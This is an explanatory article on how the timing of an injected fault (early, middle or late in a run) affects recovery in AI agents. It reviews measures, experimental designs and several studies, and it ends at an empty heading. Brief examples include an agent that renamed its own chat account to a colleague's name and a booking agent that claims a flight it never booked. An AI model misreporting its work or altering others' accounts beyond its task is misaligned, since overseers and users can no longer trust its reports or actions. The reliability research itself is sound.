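# How the timing of an injected fault affects recovery in AI agents

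## What a fault, an injection point and a recovery are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or searching a database, sees the result, and chooses again until it finishes or runs out of steps. Researchers test how well an agent copes with problems by using fault injection, a method from older computer engineering. They deliberately introduce one fault into a run, such as a false search result or a tool error, and check whether the agent still completes the task. The outcome varies with the agent, the task and the kind of fault. It can also vary with whether the fault arrives near the start, middle or end of the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a useful claim about recovery has to state the conditions under which it was measured, including the timing of the fault.

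A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. A step is one action by the agent together with its result. Some studies instead count turns, which are exchanges of messages and can each contain several steps. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, these tests always measure the model together with its harness, the software that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

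### One task, three injection points

Suppose an agent has to add a new option to a program. The option's default value belongs in a settings file, `config/settings.toml`, and several parts of the program must read it from there. The repository also holds an old copy, `config/old/settings.toml`, which the program no longer loads. When nothing goes wrong, the agent needs 40 steps. It reads code in steps 1 to 10, writes code in steps 11 to 30, and runs tests and fixes bugs in steps 31 to 40. That is an ordinary length for a run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,794 runs of coding agents that work through a command line, with more than 63,000 steps in all, or about 35 per run.

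The fault is a false file path. When the agent searches for the settings file, the search returns the path to the abandoned copy. The injection point, written d, is the step at which this happens. At d = 5, the agent has read a few files and written nothing, and 35 steps of the normal run remain. At d = 20, it has done half of its writing, using the correct path, and looks the file up again before doing the rest. At d = 35, the code already works, and the agent needs the path for one last edit.

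A fault does not always cause harm at its injection point. An agent that receives the false path at step 5 may not open the settings file until step 12. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately records the first message or tool call whose content depends on the affected fact. The agent may see evidence against the fault, such as a directory listing that shows both files, before or after that first use. The order depends largely on the agent, since it decides what to look at next.

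### Kinds of fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. In the example, the search result is the fault, the agent's mistaken belief and its edits to the wrong file are errors, and an option that does not work is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites them or because the system never uses the damaged part of the state. From here on, "fault" always means something an experimenter put into the run, and "natural error" means a mistake the agent makes on its own.

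A loud fault produces an error message, while a silent one looks like a normal result. If the search returned a path to a file that does not exist, the agent would get "file not found" when it tried to open it. The abandoned copy opens without an error, so the fault is silent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used three loud faults and one silent one. The loud faults were a timeout, a tool missing from the list of available tools, and a call rejected as it would be if someone had renamed a parameter. In the silent fault, the call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

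Faults also differ in how long they last. The ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests loud and silent faults in both transient and permanent forms. Its transient faults affect only the first call, so a retry works. Its permanent faults leave the tool unusable or its output corrupted for the rest of the run, so the agent has to find another route or stop. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), however, a retry after a transient fault succeeds only half the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response and whether a retry can succeed. The definition doesn't include a step number, so chance determines when a fault occurs.

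A fault is called transient if its source is short-lived, even if its effects last. If only the first search returns the false path, a second search would correct the error. But when the fault is silent, the agent has no reason to search again. The false path then stays in its context, the text the model reads before each new action, for the rest of the run, so a fault that lasted one step can affect the next 35.

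The same false path can enter the example at four places:

- In a tool result, the search returns it.
- In the agent's own action, the experimenter changes the path inside a command the agent has just issued. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) covers a relative of this case, hardware faults that corrupt the model's output and leave, for example, a malformed tool call.
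- In the reasoning, the experimenter inserts a sentence placing the settings in the old folder, and the agent carries on from there. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, do something similar with science problems. They add a statement that contradicts an earlier result, or a suggestion to use an unsuitable method.
- In the environment's state, the experimenter edits the repository itself, so that a start-up script points to the old file.

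Unlike the others, the last of these remains after the agent's memory is cleared. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a naturally occurring error of this type. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to its earlier state would have left the account with the wrong name.

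### Task recovery and local recovery

"The agent recovered" can mean two things. Task recovery means the agent completed the whole task despite the fault. Local recovery means the agent removed the fault or its effect, whether or not it then completed the task.

An agent can recover locally and still fail the task, or complete the task without recovering locally. The agent in the example might find the correct settings file at step 38 and move its edits there, but reach its step budget, the largest number of steps it may take, before the tests pass. Or it might never discover the mistake but happen to write the default value into both files. The option then works and the task counts as complete, although the agent never corrected its false belief. Task recovery is therefore judged by the final state of the environment. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say in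 its closing message that it has booked a flight when the database contains no booking.

Local recovery takes more work to score because someone has to decide what counts as removal. Zhu and colleagues accept three responses: a retry after a transient fault, an alternative route, and a sensible decision to stop when the task has become impossible. They score these responses separately from task success. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* traces local recovery from malformed tool calls to two mechanisms: the agent sees that the intended change did not happen and issues a corrected call, or it compares its call with the tool's specification and finds the mismatch. Lyu and colleagues track a fault's effects from turn to turn and sort them into those confined to the turn where they first appear, those that spread and later vanish, and those still present at the end.

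Experiments that report only a pass or a fail discard all of this, including the point at which a failed run reached lock-in. Zhao and colleagues define lock-in as the step after which they observe no correct recovery. They call it an observation because it does not prove that the agent could not have recovered.

### The drop and the retained share

To measure how much a fault at injection point d harms performance, an experimenter compares paired runs of the same task, with and without the fault, under the same settings. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so the comparison needs success rates over many runs. Let S_clean be the success rate without the fault and S_fault(d) the rate with the fault at d. Two measures are in common use.

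The drop is D(d) = S_clean − S_fault(d), in percentage points. Lyu and colleagues report their results this way.

The retained share is S_fault(d) / S_clean, the success rate under the fault as a fraction of the clean rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio fault robustness and caps it at 1.

A drop of 10 points can describe quite different amounts of damage, as these invented figures show:

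| Clean success | Success with the fault | Drop | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 89% |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | 67% |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 67% |

The fault eliminates one in nine successes in the top row and one in three in the middle row, although the drop is the same in both. The bottom row also loses one in three, but its clean success rate is 90%, so the drop is three times as large. Because the drop can never exceed S_clean, an agent that rarely succeeds will always look robust by that measure.

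The drop in success and the retained share also disagree in published results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the tools of many models. DeepSeek-V3-0324's success rate fell from 47% to 31% on the τ²-bench tasks and from 25% to 17% on the VitaBench tasks. Judged by the drop (16 points against 8), the model looks twice as fragile on τ²-bench, but the retained shares are almost equal (66% against 68%). On a set of search questions, the same model went from 21% to 22% with noise, which is well within chance variation. The retained share is capped at 1 for such cases, though the cap also removes chance gains from the averages while leaving chance losses in.

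The choice of measure matters less within a single experiment. If every injection point uses the same tasks, S_clean is one fixed number, and both measures rank the injection points in the same order. The choice matters more when comparing studies, or when late injection points use different tasks from early ones. This difference in tasks can easily happen by accident, because only long runs reach step 35.

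### Step 20 or halfway

Researchers give the injection point either as an absolute position (step 20) or as a relative one (halfway). In the 40-step task, these are the same point. In a 120-step task, step 20 is a sixth of the way through, and a 15-step task has no step 20.

Absolute position tracks how much the agent has already done and how much text has accumulated in its context. Relative position tracks how much of the task is finished. Neither determines how many steps remain. For example, the halfway point leaves 20 steps in the short task and 60 in the long one. If context length causes a timing effect, results from tasks of different lengths should match when compared at the same step number. If the share of work finished causes it, they should match when compared at the same fraction of the task.

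Studies give an error's position either as a step number or as a fraction of the run. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which examines agents that operate phones, groups errors by the number of steps the agent had taken before them. Zhao and colleagues also use step numbers, and report a median of step 7 for the error that decides a failed run. Wang and colleagues, in the study with the renamed account, use fractions and put the median origin of a failure at 0.18 of the run. In their two main groups, typical runs had 33 and nine steps, so that fraction corresponds to about step 6 in one group and falls before step 2 in the other. Whether a turn counts as "late" also depends on the length of the run. The science tasks of Lyu and colleagues last between 3 and 13 turns, so turn 3 is the last turn of the shortest task but an early turn of the longest.

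Relative position also depends on the total length of the task, which the fault can change. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A fault at operation 10 is then halfway through the planned task but an eighth of the way through the actual run. It is safer to use the length of the clean run, but the position and the length must still use the same unit. Kraishan set the fault to fire on the first suitable call at or after a step number equal to half the number of user turns. Because one turn can take several calls, the median fault arrived at step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions had a median of 7 calls.

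### Two opposed expectations

A depth curve plots recovery, or the loss of success, against the injection point. There are good reasons to expect it to slope either way.

An early fault has more time to spread. An agent that takes the false path at step 5 can write twenty steps of code around the wrong file before a test exposes the problem, and all of that code may need changing. If the fault comes at step 35, only one edit is left for it to affect. Lyu and colleagues describe how an early error can stay embedded in the trajectory and keep influencing later decisions. If this spread is the main effect of timing, early faults should be the worst.

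But an agent has more time to notice an early fault, and little time left to repair a late one. The same paper gives this as a possible reason why a fault close to the final decisions might do more harm. *AndroidFlux* adds that an early mistake uses up little context and is easy to retry, whereas a late mistake comes after a long history has built up. On this view, late faults should do the most harm.

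An early fault gives the agent more steps in which to discover the problem, but it can also leave more work to undo. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step after the fault the agent has a 5% chance of discovering that the path is false. It then makes the discovery in 83% of runs if 35 steps are left, 64% if 20 are left, and 23% if 5 are left. In the runs where the agent discovers the problem, it takes 13 steps on average after the early fault (35 steps left) and 3 after the late one (5 steps left), so the early fault leaves more work to undo. Whether the early fault ends up better or worse depends on how hard that work is to undo and how many spare steps the budget allows.

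The effect of timing also depends on the kind of fault. A loud fault comes with an error message, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. If it occurs early, the agent still has more steps for repair, and the fault has much less chance to spread. With a silent fault, both the number of steps left and the chance to spread have their full effect on recovery. Recovery also may not steadily improve or worsen as the fault is injected later. A fault at step 20 could be the worst of the three if the agent by then has enough finished work to damage and too few steps left to redo it.

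## How experimenters place a fault, and what can distort the comparison

A depth curve requires faults at several known points in runs that are otherwise alike. Experimenters commonly place a fault at a fixed call, at each step with a set probability, on one particular tool, or at a restored point in a recorded run. These methods differ in how much control they give over the injection point, and each can produce a slope unrelated to timing.

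### Four ways to place a fault

The simplest design counts the agent's tool calls and tampers with one of them. *AgentCheck* (2026), a testing tool for agents, records every tool response in a clean run, then reruns the agent on the same responses, changing only the one at a call number the user picks. Doing this at calls 5, 20 and 35 gives three points on a depth curve. But a language model may take different steps each time, so the 20th call could be a file search in one run and a test in the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tying a fault to a named event in the run instead of a clock time, and discarding any trial in which the fault missed its intended point.

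A second design gives every call the same chance of a fault. Rabanser and colleagues set that chance at 0.2. Write λ for the probability per step, and suppose the draws are independent. A run of n steps escapes every fault with probability (1 − λ)^n, so

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − λ)^n.

With λ = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault is 41% in a 5-step run, 65% in a 10-step run and 98.5% in a 40-step run. The 40-step run also has four faults on average, compared with one in the 10-step run. If performance drops more on long tasks in such a test, the cause could be the timing of the faults, their number, or the difficulty of long tasks. An agent that takes unnecessary steps also meets more faults than one that goes straight to the answer.

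Sorting the faults afterwards by the step where they occurred doesn't solve this. With λ = 0.1, a run reaches step 35 without an earlier fault only 2.8% of the time (0.9^34), so nearly every late fault lands on a run that earlier faults have already disturbed. To get a depth curve, the experimenter can instead pick one step at random for each run and inject a single fault there.

The stated fault probability can also differ from the rate at which errors reach the agent. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software around each tool retries a faulted call up to three times before any error reaches the agent, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode is written, the agent saw an error on about 2% of calls, and its chance of seeing at least one in ten calls was 19%, not the 89% implied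 by the stated probability. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) used the same fault schedule for every recovery method it compared. This makes the methods comparable, but it doesn't separate a task's length from its exposure to faults.

A third design attaches the fault to one tool, so the timing depends on when the agent calls that tool. Agents usually call certain tools at certain points in a task, such as search near the start and submission near the end, so the kind of fault and its position tend to change together. If the agent uses one tool throughout, an experimenter can still measure how recovery varies with depth by faulting that tool's first, fifth or tenth call. The fault's duration also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent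 schedules. A permanent fault that begins at step 5 can spoil many later calls, while one that begins at step 35 may spoil only one.

Checkpoint replay gives the most control. The experimenter records a run, restores it to a chosen step, inserts the fault and lets the agent continue live. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run by re-executing every recorded action from the start and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) feeds the recorded results back to the system one at a time and stops if a call doesn't match the record. The experimenter can restore the same run to steps 5, 20 and 35, so everything before each fault comes from the same history.

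Replay also lets experimenters test different agents in the same situation. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gave 12 models the same states, taken from just after 129 natural errors, though not every model ran in every environment. Most of the models were continuing a history that another model had written. Before testing the models, the researchers checked whether each error could be fixed. They found a working fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. No run corrected any of the 15. A depth curve built from natural errors would be misleading if more of the unfixable ones occurred late.

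A restored run may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) restored 24 saved states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. The saved and restored states had identical checksums, but the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number stream that decided which calls would fail, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing copies alone would have missed the problem, because the five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another. The final outcome never changed, and the study did not measure the effect on a language model's behavior.

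### Planned and actual timing

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials across six models and 24 tasks, intending to inject faults halfway through each task. However, he calculated the midpoint from user turns instead of calls, and 42.1% of the faults arrived at step 1 or 2. The median fault arrived at step 3, which is close to halfway through a 7-call reference solution, but many runs were much longer than the reference. Of the clean runs, 23% reached the 15-call limit, and step 3 is only a fifth of the way through a run of that length.

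Timing also varied with the type of fault. A timeout or a wrong value could affect any call, but the missing tool and the renamed parameter could take effect only when the agent called a particular tool.

| Fault | Median step | Trials in which it fired | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 2 | 99% | 59.6% |
| Wrong value | 2 | 97% | 60.4% |
| Renamed parameter | 5 | 74% | 59.2% |
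| Missing tool | 5 | 71% | 39.9% |

A run counts as "recovered" here if it ended in exactly the same state as a separate clean run by the same model. Two clean runs match only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for runs with an injected fault. Only the missing tool clearly lowers the match rate below it.

The low recovery rate for the missing tool probably reflects the kind of fault rather than its timing. The rate was 20 points lower than for the timeout, and the missing tool also arrived later, at a median of step 5 instead of step 2. Comparing only these two faults could therefore make later faults look worse. But the renamed parameter also arrived at a median of step 5, and agents recovered from it about as often as from a timeout.

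The table also omits more than a quarter of the trials of the two tool-specific faults, which Kraishan excluded because the fault never fired. In the remaining trials, the agent chose to call the affected tool, and these trials may differ from those in which it found another way or stopped early.

### Selection by survival

A run can only receive a fault at step 30 if it lasts that long, which can make timing appear to affect recovery when it doesn't. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and take 10 steps, and the other half are hard and take 40. Agents recover from a fault in 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, whenever the fault arrives. Injection at step 5 reaches all the tasks, so the recovery rate averages 70%. Injection at step 30 reaches only the hard tasks, so the rate drops 20 points to 50% because the mix of tasks has changed.

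Including the runs that never received a fault still distorts the comparison. Easy tasks assigned a fault at step 30 finish at step 10, before the fault occurs, and count as successes if every task succeeds without a fault. The overall success rate for step 30 is then 75%, which makes late faults look milder than early ones. Using only the hard tasks gives the right answer, because their recovery rate is 50% at both points. Placing the faults at the same fraction of each task also works in this example, because every fraction then includes the same mix of tasks. *AndroidFlux* is subject to this problem because it groups errors by the number of steps before them.

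Survival can also distort results within a single task. Suppose half the runs of a task are going well and would recover 90% of the time, while the other half are going badly and would recover 50% of the time. If the agent gives up before step 30 in half of the bad runs, the runs that remain are better than average. Recovery is then 70% for a fault at step 5 and 77% for one at step 30, although timing again has no effect on any run's chance of recovery. An experimenter who restores checkpoints only from successful runs avoids this distortion, but the results then apply only to runs that were going well.

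### Unequal faults, steps and evidence

Even within one task, early and late faults may differ in kind. Early calls mostly read information and late ones often change something, so "one wrong value" can mean a misread file at step 5 and a wrong payment at step 35. Recovery can also depend on where the fault enters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that moved an identical wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Experimenters who plant early faults in the agent's reasoning and late ones in tool results could mistake this effect for an effect of timing.

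The number of steps left usually changes with the injection point. Under Kraishan's limit of 15 calls, a fault at step 2 leaves 13 calls and a fault at step 5 leaves 10. Later faults hit the limit more often, in 29% and 32% of trials, against 25% and 26% for earlier ones. But later faults also took more work to repair, so the results can't separate the effect of having fewer calls left from the effect of the added repair work.

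Whether a difference in the number of steps left after the fault distorts the comparison depends on the question. Someone who runs agents under a 50-step limit wants to know how much harm a late fault does under that limit, so they should keep the limit in the experiment. A researcher who wants to know whether agents get worse at recovering as a run goes on has to give them the same number of steps after the fault, whenever it occurs.

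Silent faults add another difficulty, because the agent needs to see something that contradicts them. He and colleagues measured how much this varies in simulated airline and retail customer service. They ran five model configurations on 120 cases, for 1,191 runs with faults, and used a case only if the configuration had first solved the task without a fault. They also required proof that a normal sequence of calls could reveal the truth before the agent used the false fact. Timely evidence was therefore always available, but agents did not always come across it.

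For two of the four faults, an altered return date and an altered payment type, the evidence contradicting the fault came in the same tool result as the fault. The other two required the agent to connect or look up more information. One swapped an option on an item the customer had ordered. Contradicting evidence arrived before the agent first used the false option in 40 of 91 runs, afterwards in 49, and never in 2. The other suppressed a change to a booking while the tool reported success. Whether the agent saw the unchanged booking in time depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6-luna did in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in its 30.

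Agents acted on the swapped option in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came first, and in 32 of 33 when it came later. This comparison alone can't show that the evidence caused the difference, since agents that look things up may be more careful in general. A paired test gives somewhat stronger support. When the researchers removed a cue that had prompted agents to reread the booking, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which agents accepted the false report of success rose from 76 to all 115. Seeing the evidence did not guarantee recovery, however. Agents acted on the altered return date in all 149 runs that included it, although the contradiction was visible to them from the start.

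He and colleagues did not compare early and late injection points, but their results matter for any study that does. An early fault leaves the agent more time to find evidence that contradicts it, but a late fault may arrive after the agent has already seen the correct information. In the settings-file example, an agent that receives the false path at step 20 has already used the correct one for several steps, while an agent that receives it at step 5 has nothing to compare it with. Experimenters should therefore record the relevant evidence the agent sees both before and after the injection.

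### A clean timing experiment

The experimenter would begin with recorded clean runs and keep only tasks whose runs extend past the latest injection point. For the 40-step example, this means restoring one run to steps 5, 20 and 35, inserting the false path at each, and letting the agent continue. Several things should be the same at all three points:

- The task, the agent and its settings, and whether the agent is continuing its own history or another model's.
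- The fault's content, its place of entry, how long it lasts, and whether it is loud or silent.
- Whether a fix exists, how much contradicting evidence the agent has already seen, and how many calls it would need to find more.
- The number of steps the agent may take after the fault.
- The rule for counting runs, which the experimenter should fix in advance, including what happens to a run in which the fault never fires.

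Each injection point also needs its own control. *ReplayRCA*, which tests repairs to failed runs, uses a placebo that replays the agent's original action at the chosen step through the same restoring process, then lets the agent continue afresh. The same method suits fault injection. For example, the harm from a fault at step 20 is the success rate after a placebo at that step minus the success rate after the fault, so any damage from the restoring process largely cancels out.

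One pair of runs per injection point isn't enough. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares matched runs of coding agents with and without a saved checkpoint, could not fix the model's random choices, and the difference within a single pair could change sign. It therefore repeated the unstable comparisons and kept every result. An experimenter needs about 350 independent runs at each injection point to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% recovery at the usual 5% significance level. Runs that repeat the same few tasks provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

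However careful the experimenter is, the agent will have a longer context and more finished work at step 35 than at step 5. These differences are part of what makes a fault late, and a depth curve measures their combined effect. To separate them, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed, for example by padding the history at step 5 with harmless text until it is as long as the history at step 35. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose this kind of length-matched history as one of their controls.

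## Agent experiments that compare early, middle and late faults

When Lyu and colleagues injected faults into multi-turn science problems, late faults did more damage on average than early ones. The phone experiments in *AndroidFlux* seem to suggest the opposite, since undoing an agent's mistake helped more when the mistake came early. But the two studies used very different tasks and faults and measured different things.

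### Faults planted in science problems

Lyu and colleagues took 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics from four existing benchmarks. A language model split each problem into 3 to 13 turns that depend on one another, and human reviewers checked the result. The agent receives and answers one turn at a time, with its earlier answers still in context. In a 12-turn chemistry task, for example, most turns ask about a compound that the agent identified one or two turns earlier.

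The researchers then inserted 13 types of fault into the material the agent receives. Four types change how the problem is stated, four change the evidence, three affect the reasoning and two affect the conclusion. Some contain nothing false. For example, one replaces a term with a synonym, such as "nucleon number" for "mass number", and another gives a mass in grams instead of kilograms. An agent that reads carefully should perform just as well with either of these changes. Other faults remove a number the agent needs, contradict an earlier result, or treat a correlation as proof of a cause.

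Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek attempted the clean and faulted versions live, three times each. A run succeeded only if the final answer was right and the reasoning behind it was valid. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models, judged the runs alongside human annotators. The judges had no information about which model had produced a run or whether it contained a fault. If Claude and the annotators disagreed, the run counted as a failure.

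The kind of fault made a large difference. With one fault per run, success fell by an average of 9 points for faults in the problem statement, 22 for faults in evidence, 32 for faults in conclusions and 51 for faults in reasoning.

For the timing comparison, the researchers used only the seven types that they could move to another turn without changing what the fault meant. They give average drops for three of these. Averaging their per-model figures, with equal weight for each model, gives all seven:

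| Fault | Early | Middle | Late | Models with a larger drop late than early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed terminology | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7 of 8 |
| Changed units | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 6 of 8 |
| Changed symbols | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Omitted condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 | 5 of 8 |
| Contradicted earlier result | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 | 7 of 8 |
| Correlation treated as cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 8 of 8 |
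| Unsuitable method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 7 of 8 |

Every type of fault lowers performance more when injected late than when injected early, but the pattern in between varies. The damage rises steadily from early to late for changed terminology, changed units and an unsuitable method. An omitted condition does the least harm in the middle, and the correlation fault does the most harm there. For changed symbols, the differences are small and the models are evenly split.

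Some models also break the pattern. Changed terminology barely affected Claude Opus 5 at any position, and GPT-5.5 lost about 7 points whether the change came early or late. Both GPT models lost slightly less from late changes of unit than from early ones. The averages for an unsuitable method depend heavily on Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose drop went from 43 points early to 75 late. Without that model, the average drop is 29 points early, 34 in the middle and 32 late, so it no longer peaks late. Claude Opus 5 lost 23 points from an early unsuitable method and 16 from a late one. The researchers publish no confidence intervals for these figures, and differences of a few points for a single model could easily be due to chance.

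The correlation fault has by far the largest timing effect, and the paper's example suggests why a late version can be so damaging. The agent is interpreting a test in which bacteria lost their resistance to an antibiotic after a chemical treatment. At turn 3, it correctly answers that a single before-and-after run with no untreated control can't establish a cause. The faulted message at turn 4 then asks what causal effect the treatment has demonstrated. The agent replies that the treatment eliminated the resistance, and by the last turn it states a specific genetic mechanism as fact. It still had its correct answer in context, but the message had changed the question and only two turns remained.

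### Whether the positions use the same tasks

"Early", "middle" and "late" refer to a fault's place among the points in a task where that fault makes sense, not to fixed turn numbers or fractions of the task. A task with only one suitable point can't supply all three positions, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks each position includes or whether all three use the same tasks.

Judging by the published percentages, the middle and late averages for the correlation fault probably come from different sets of tasks, and the late set may be quite small. Five of the eight models have late drops that are multiples of 1/78 after rounding, which is what 26 tasks with three runs each would produce. Several of the middle drops, such as 81.82 and 87.27 points, can't come from 78 runs.

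A single correlation fault lowers scores by an average of 66.7 points in the main experiment but by 87.7 in the single-fault condition of a separate experiment on repeated faults. Both used the same models and fault type, so the tasks, or the turns where the fault arrived, must have differed. This 21-point difference is larger than the gap between early and late faults for six of the seven fault types. The exception is the correlation fault, whose 36-point gap is harder to attribute to a different mix of tasks, especially as all eight models show it. For the other six, a different mix of tasks is a serious alternative explanation to timing.

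### Scores for individual turns

Lyu and colleagues also scored each turn on whether its information was correct, whether it advanced the task and whether its reasoning was valid. They averaged these scores from the faulted turn to the end of the task. A late fault leaves fewer turns to average over, so each bad turn counts for more. In a 10-turn task, a fault that spoils one turn lowers the score by one ninth if it occurs at turn 2 and by half if it occurs at turn 9.

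This could explain some of the rise in the turn scores. For changed terminology, valid reasoning drops by an average of 2.6 points after an early fault and 9.5 after a late one. The turn scores can also rank fault positions in the opposite order from task success. An early correlation fault lowers valid reasoning by 25 points and a late one by 20, but the late fault reduces the number of successful tasks by nearly twice as much. Task success is the better measure for comparing positions because it has one value per run, however many turns follow the fault.

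The turn scores are more useful for showing when the harm appears. The researchers compared each faulted run with its clean partner and recorded the first turn on which the faulted run did worse. When changed terminology did harm, the harm was immediate in 94% of cases. The harm took at least two more turns to appear in 74% of cases with a false citation and 58% with altered data, because it appeared only when the agent used the false information.

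Neither of these slow faults is in the timing table, because the researchers did not test evidence faults at different positions. This omission probably favors the finding that late faults are worse. A false citation placed near the end has few turns left to cause damage, so false citations might well do less harm the later they appear.

Once harm had spread past the turn where it first appeared, agents removed it by the final turn in only 17.1% of cases. In the changed-terminology example, the agent takes "nucleon number" to mean the number of neutrons and reports 37 neutrons instead of 20. Three turns later, a check of protons plus neutrons gives 54 instead of the 37 stated in the problem, but the agent still doesn't revisit the term it misread.

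This low rate of correction counts somewhat against the researchers' suggestion that late faults do more harm because less time is left for repair. If agents seldom use the extra turns to fix anything, losing those turns should make little difference. The 17.1% figure combines all positions, so it can't show whether early faults get corrected more often. It also leaves out any harm that agents corrected before it spread, and such corrections might also depend on timing.

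### Phone agents restarted around an error

*AndroidFlux* studies errors that agents make on their own instead of planted faults. The agents operate a simulated Android phone by tapping, swiping and typing, and a program checks whether the task was completed. The timing analysis covers 312 recorded episodes in which one of 21 models made a mistake. An automatic labelling system, built on Gemini Flash 3.0, marked the first error in each episode. On runs that humans had also labelled, about 91% of the steps it marked were real errors, but it missed about half of the real errors.

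The researchers restored each episode to the state just before the error and to the state just after it, then had 18 agents continue from both. The gain from rewinding is the difference in success between the two starting points. The agents received a summary of the earlier steps that didn't mention that anything had gone wrong or that another model might have taken those steps.

A second comparison left the error in place and took one further action on the agent's behalf. The action came from a run that later succeeded in one version and from a run that later failed in the other. The difference between the two versions is the gain from supplying a good recovery action. Only 196 of the 312 episodes had both versions.

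| Steps before the error | Episodes | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a good recovery action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 points | −1.01 points |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 points | +7.55 points |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 points | +5.86 points |

Rewinding did better than the recovery action by 9.77 points for the earliest errors and worse by 2.44 points for the latest, a shift of 12.22 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8). The shift was in the same direction for 17 of the 18 agents, and also when the researchers grouped episodes by difficulty or length.

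That interval applies to the two gains combined. More than half of the shift comes from the recovery action becoming more useful, and the remaining 5.35 points come from the fall in the rewinding gain. The researchers give no interval for that fall alone, but they do report how strongly results within an episode resemble one another, which allows a rough estimate. If the starting point changed the outcome in 20% to 40% of the pairs, the margin of error on the fall would be about 5 to 6.5 points. The evidence that early errors do more harm than late ones is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the best remedy changes.

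The shift is also weakest in the longest runs. It is 21 points in episodes of up to 10 steps and 3.29 points in those of 17 steps or more, with an interval from −9.9 to 18.0 for the longer episodes. The study counts every error after seven or more steps as late, so it provides little evidence about errors deep into a long run.

### What the rewinding gain measures

The gain from rewinding an agent to just before its error may not be a good estimate of how much the error lowered the success rate, because the rewound agent may make the same mistake again or a different one. For the 16 of 18 agents with success rates reported from both starting points, the average is 47% from just before the error and 40% from just after it, so most attempts fail even from the earlier point.

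The result also depends on how far back the agent starts. In a smaller set of 65 episodes with errors labelled by humans, GUI-Owl-32B succeeded 22% of the time from just after the error, 35% from one step before it and 43% from three steps before. The error lowered success by 14 or 22 points, depending on which earlier starting point is used for comparison. Gemini Flash 3.0 succeeded 25% of the time from just after the error, 29% from one step before it and only 11% from three steps before, so the error seems to have helped when compared with the earliest starting point. Some of the "three steps before" runs began from scratch because the error had come too early to go back that far.

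The labelling rules make rewinding one step less useful for some errors. In 47% of the 312 episodes, the error was stalling, such as tapping a button again after it had already failed. The rules don't count the first failed attempt, so they mark a later one as the error. Rewinding one step from there leaves the earlier failures in the agent's history. If late errors were more often of this kind, rewinding would help less with them even if they did as much damage as earlier ones. The paper doesn't break down error types by timing.

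It also doesn't give success rates by timing, either in the main results or in the appendix, so we can't calculate what share of successes the errors removed. That share could be the same for early and late errors. If agents succeeded 55% of the time from just before an early error and 22% from just before a late one, gains of 8.76 and 3.41 points would both be about 16% of the success rate.

An agent that takes over after step 12, for example, has only the steps left in the original budget. This barely affects either gain directly, because the two starting points are one step apart for rewinding and at the same step for the recovery action. But an agent that is about to run out of steps will fail from either starting point, which would shrink the gain for late errors.

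### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

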